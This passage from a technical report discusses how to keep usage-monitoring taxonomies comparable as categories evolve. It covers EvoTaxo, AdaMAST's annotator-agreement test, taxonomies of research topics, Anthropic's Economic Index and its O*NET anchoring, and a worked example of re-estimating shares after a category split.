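The second review clearly restrains the taxonomy's growth. Using time in the grouping appears to help the system detect new subjects. The versions without time and without definitions both ended with 8 categories, but the one without time left far more posts unclassified. These results come from a single collection, however, and *EvoTaxo* reports no repeat runs that would show how much the figures vary by chance.

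The complete system had the lowest entropy of the five methods on all three collections. Even so, an entropy of 0.79 over 19 categories is as uncertain as a choice among about ten equally likely ones. Some of this uncertainty may arise because the scoring model saw only short category names. GPT-4o-mini rated how sensibly the tree moved from broad to narrow topics at 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it had also built the taxonomies.

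None of these measures compares a category in one window with the same category in the next, so the results are evidence about fit and structure. The case for comparability rests on the design, in which none of the five actions deletes, merges or moves a category, so an edit never removes a line from a chart. But revising a definition can change what a category contains while its name stays the same.

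New subcategories also have incomplete histories, because the system goes through the posts once and does not re-sort those it has already placed. If people discussed community defence in April and the model filed their posts under a broader topic, the posts stay there after June. A chart would then exaggerate how suddenly the subject appeared. To correct this, the operator would have to re-sort the earlier posts. A second run might not add the same subcategory, because a taxonomy that grows by edits can depend on the order of the items.

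### Requiring annotators to agree

An edit can also produce a category that nobody applies consistently, so its counts fluctuate even when the behavior being classified hasn't changed. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that tests for this before accepting a taxonomy. Language models write a list of named failures, or codes, from the records of an agent's runs. Four language models then apply the codes to runs that the system held back.

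The acceptance test uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy when the average kappa over all pairs of annotators reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Two annotators have a kappa of 0.75 if, for example, they agree on 85% of cases when chance would give 40%. If the taxonomy misses either threshold, the system merges overlapping codes, adds codes for failures that no existing code describes, or relabels codes whose boundaries have shifted, and then repeats the test. Each round uses five runs, up to a maximum of five rounds.

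Cemri and colleagues point out that this shows only that annotators can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct. The test has other limits. It measures agreement on broad areas of failure, so agreement on single codes could be lower. The annotators first work independently but later discuss their choices and share a growing set of decision rules, which can raise agreement even if the definitions stay vague. With only 25 runs, a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has about a 60% chance of never appearing, so its code could pass without being tested.

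A comparison with human judgment is somewhat reassuring. Four experts had labelled 117 agent runs using a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of language models agreed with the experts on broad areas at a kappa of 0.68 when it used AdaMAST's codes and 0.52 when it used the hand-made list.

After deployment, the system can apply the current codes to recent runs and propose the same three kinds of edit. In 32 first rounds of this refinement, the median number of codes fell from 22.5 to 21. The list shrank in 21 cases, stayed the same size in nine and grew in two, with changes ranging from a 71% reduction to a 48% increase. In one long experiment on mathematics problems, where a program repeatedly rewrote the agent system, the taxonomy shrank from 36 codes to 16.

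Edits on this scale make trends in single codes hard to interpret. A code can stop appearing because the agents no longer fail in that way, or because an edit merged it into another code. In the mathematics experiment, 12 of the 28 codes in use midway no longer appeared by the 92nd round of rewriting, and Cemri and colleagues interpret this as those failures going away. Applying one version of the codes to both early and late runs could confirm this interpretation.

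AdaMAST keeps one level constant. Every code belongs to one of three groups, which cover failures of the system as a whole, of a particular role within it, and of subject knowledge. An analyst can therefore track the groups even when the codes change. In the mathematics experiment, failures tied to a role grew from 39.8% to 46.9% of the total as the program gave the agent system more roles. The groups were also the only part that carried over reliably between settings. Across six domains, a pair of taxonomies shared on average only 14% of the codes that appeared in either one.

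### Evidence from research papers

Much of the work on maintaining taxonomies concerns scientific literature. Ji and colleagues study taxonomies of research topics that change quickly. One of their examples is GraphRAG, a technique in which a language model looks up information organized as a graph. Microsoft introduced it in 2024, and by January 2026 more than 730 papers had used or discussed it.

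They describe two kinds of change besides splitting a broad category. A new category can appear beside existing ones, or a new parent can group several categories that were separate. Grouping disrupts a time series the least, because the old categories still exist under the new parent.

In one study's experiments, rebuilding the taxonomy from scratch raised cost and running time by up to 3.9 times. Building a small taxonomy from the new papers and merging it into the old one reduced performance by 14% to 18%. The study's own method, which updates the existing structure using the new papers and a selected part of the old evidence, was 3.1 times as fast as full retraining.

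These figures support careful incremental updates, but they may not carry over to monitoring. The method takes its categories from the sections where researchers organize earlier work, so experts have already done much of the sorting. Ji and colleagues expect it to work in other fields if someone replaces this step. Chat transcripts have no comparable passages where users classify their own requests. A category of requests can also become empty, because a monitoring window contains only new items. This rarely happens to a category of papers, because papers accumulate.

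TaxoAdapt is also a method for research papers, but it has been tested on Reddit posts. It starts with a taxonomy from a language model, sorts the whole collection into it, expands the tree and repeats. On *EvoTaxo*'s collections, it produced 60 to 63 lowest-level categories, compared with 19 to 27 for *EvoTaxo*'s own system, and processed four to five times as much text. It left fewer posts unclassified on the forum about raids (20% against 23%) but more on both opiate collections (30% against 22%). Repeated passes are practical for a fixed set of papers, but a monitor that receives millions of messages a day would have to work from samples.

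### Anchoring to an outside list

Besides using the learned taxonomy, an operator can also sort items into categories that someone else maintains. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and also publishes request clusters that its software learns from the conversations.

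The fixed list makes trends easy to report. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares three samples taken between December 2024 and August 2025. Tasks from education and library work rose from 9.3% of the total to 12.4%, while business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3%. Some small categories changed proportionally much more. Searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%, probably because Anthropic had added web search to the product.

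But a fixed list has arbitrary boundaries too. O*NET contains two nearly identical tasks about modifying existing software to correct errors. One task's share rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, while the other's fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. An analyst who charted only one of them would report either a rise or a fall in requests for corrections, depending on which task they chose. The combined share fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. Appel and colleagues combine seven such tasks when they report that debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

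A fixed list also doesn't keep a series comparable when the software that applies the list changes. The reports also sort conversations into five fixed modes of working with Claude, some of which count as automation because the user hands over the task. The second report used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for classification and the third used Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the August conversations as automation. Appel and colleagues ran Sonnet 3.7 on the same conversations and got 45%. Automation had risen since the earlier reports under either model, but four points of the 49% came from the change of classifier. They also write that automation exceeded augmentation, the more collaborative way of working, for the first time, but the margin was small, so that claim could depend on which model did the sorting.

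The learned clusters show distinctions that the list lacks. About 5% of traffic from business customers who connect to Claude through their own software went to developing and evaluating AI systems. O*NET has no obvious place for this work apart from general computing tasks. Anthropic's June 2026 report used request clusters to see which uses of its coding agent changed most at weekends. Backend architecture and debugging programming interfaces declined, while designing AI agents grew. All of these would probably count as computer work in a chart of occupational groups.

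The learned clusters are less useful for detecting rare kinds of request. To protect privacy, Appel and colleagues dropped any request cluster with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts, while the minimum for most other categories was 15 conversations and five accounts. In their sample of a million conversations, a task on the list could therefore appear with as little as 0.0015% of the total, but a learned cluster needed at least 0.05%.

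It is also unclear whether clusters from one release are comparable with those from the next. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies data from one week in November 2025, identifies a request cluster by its name and its level in a three-level tree. It lists no permanent identifier and does not state whether a cluster with the same name in another release has the same boundaries. Analysts should therefore treat each release as a separately learned taxonomy until Anthropic indicates otherwise.

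The published history is also short. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the public collection of the data, includes cluster-level data from March 2025. The trees of clusters begin only in September 2025, according to the R-universe manual for a third-party tool that reads the releases. The tool can show the same measure from two releases side by side. This works for O*NET tasks because they keep their names, but matching by name is unreliable for learned clusters.

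The outside list can link two learned taxonomies. Each time the operator re-learns the clusters, a model matches every new cluster to a task on the list, so the operator can keep comparing counts by task even though the clusters have changed. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* reports largely similar results from matching whole clusters and matching single conversations, which supports this method for broad occupational groups. The method is therefore more reliable for the share of all computing work than for a single task like correcting errors, where one misplaced cluster could change the result.

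Fixed questions can also help keep releases comparable. The documentation from January 2026 lists several that Anthropic's software answers for every conversation, including whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal, and whether the task succeeded. Anthropic's March report (2026) built on the same framework to cover a week in February. Answers to an unchanged question remain comparable across releases even if the request clusters don't, though the same caution about new classifiers applies.

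### A crosswalk for a split category

Suppose a monitoring team has used a frozen taxonomy since January, and "coding help" has held 30% of items each month. In July the team publishes a new version that replaces "coding help" with "code snippets" and "project edits". A few items also move to or from other categories. The team wants to know how common project edits were in the first half of the year.

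A team that has kept the old items can re-classify all of them or only a sample. For example, it could draw 400 of January's items from "coding help" and 400 from everything else, then sort them into the new categories.

| Old category in January | Code snippets | Project edits | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help (30% of items) | 300 | 80 | 20 |
| Everything else (70% of items) | 4 | 4 | 392 |

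To estimate the share of a new category j, the team weights each row by the size of the old category. If P_t(i) is the share of old category i in window t, m_i is the number of items sampled from it, and n_ij is how many of these landed in j, then

$$\hat P_t(j)=\sum_i P_t(i)\,r_{ij},\qquad r_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{m_i}$$

Project edits made up 80 of 400 items in the first row and 4 of 400 in the second, so their estimated share in January is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 6.7%. The same calculation gives 23.2% for code snippets. The two add up to 29.9%, almost exactly the old 30%, but a matching total doesn't prove that a split was clean. Here, 5% of "coding help" moved to other categories, and items from outside "coding help" replaced nearly all of it.

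The standard error measures the uncertainty from using a sample:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_i P_t(i)^2\,\frac{r_{ij}(1-r_{ij})}{m_i}}$$

For project edits it is 0.69 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way.

The team already knows how large "coding help" was in each month. But January's table is reliable for the other months only if the mix inside that category stayed the same, and drift changes that mix. Suppose the team also samples March and June, and finds that project edits make up 30% of "coding help" in March and 70% in June, with the other row unchanged.

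| Month | Old "coding help" | Project edits, using January's table | Project edits, using that month's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 6.7% | 6.7% ± 1.4 |
| March | 30% | 6.7% | 9.7% ± 1.5 |
| June | 30% | 6.7% | 21.7% ± 1.5 |

January's table produces a flat line, although project edits more than tripled. The error in June is 15 points, about ten times the sampling margin, and a larger January sample would not reduce it. The team therefore needs a fresh sample for each month it wants to restore. Six months at 800 items each is 4,800 classifications, which would cost roughly $15 at the Oracle researchers' estimate of about a third of a cent for sorting each new support chat.

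Classifier mistakes add an error that the margins don't include. Suppose the model puts 90% of real project edits in the category, along with 2% of all other items. If the true share is p, the reported share will be 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p). The 6.7% reported for January then means a true share of 5.3%, and the 21.7% reported for June means 22.4%, so the real increase was about 17 points rather than 15. Reviewers can estimate the two error rates by reading a sample of the classified items, and the team can then correct the series.

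This correction works for every month only if the error rates stay constant. The team should use the same model and prompt for all samples and check the rates again in June, when project edits may look different from those in January.
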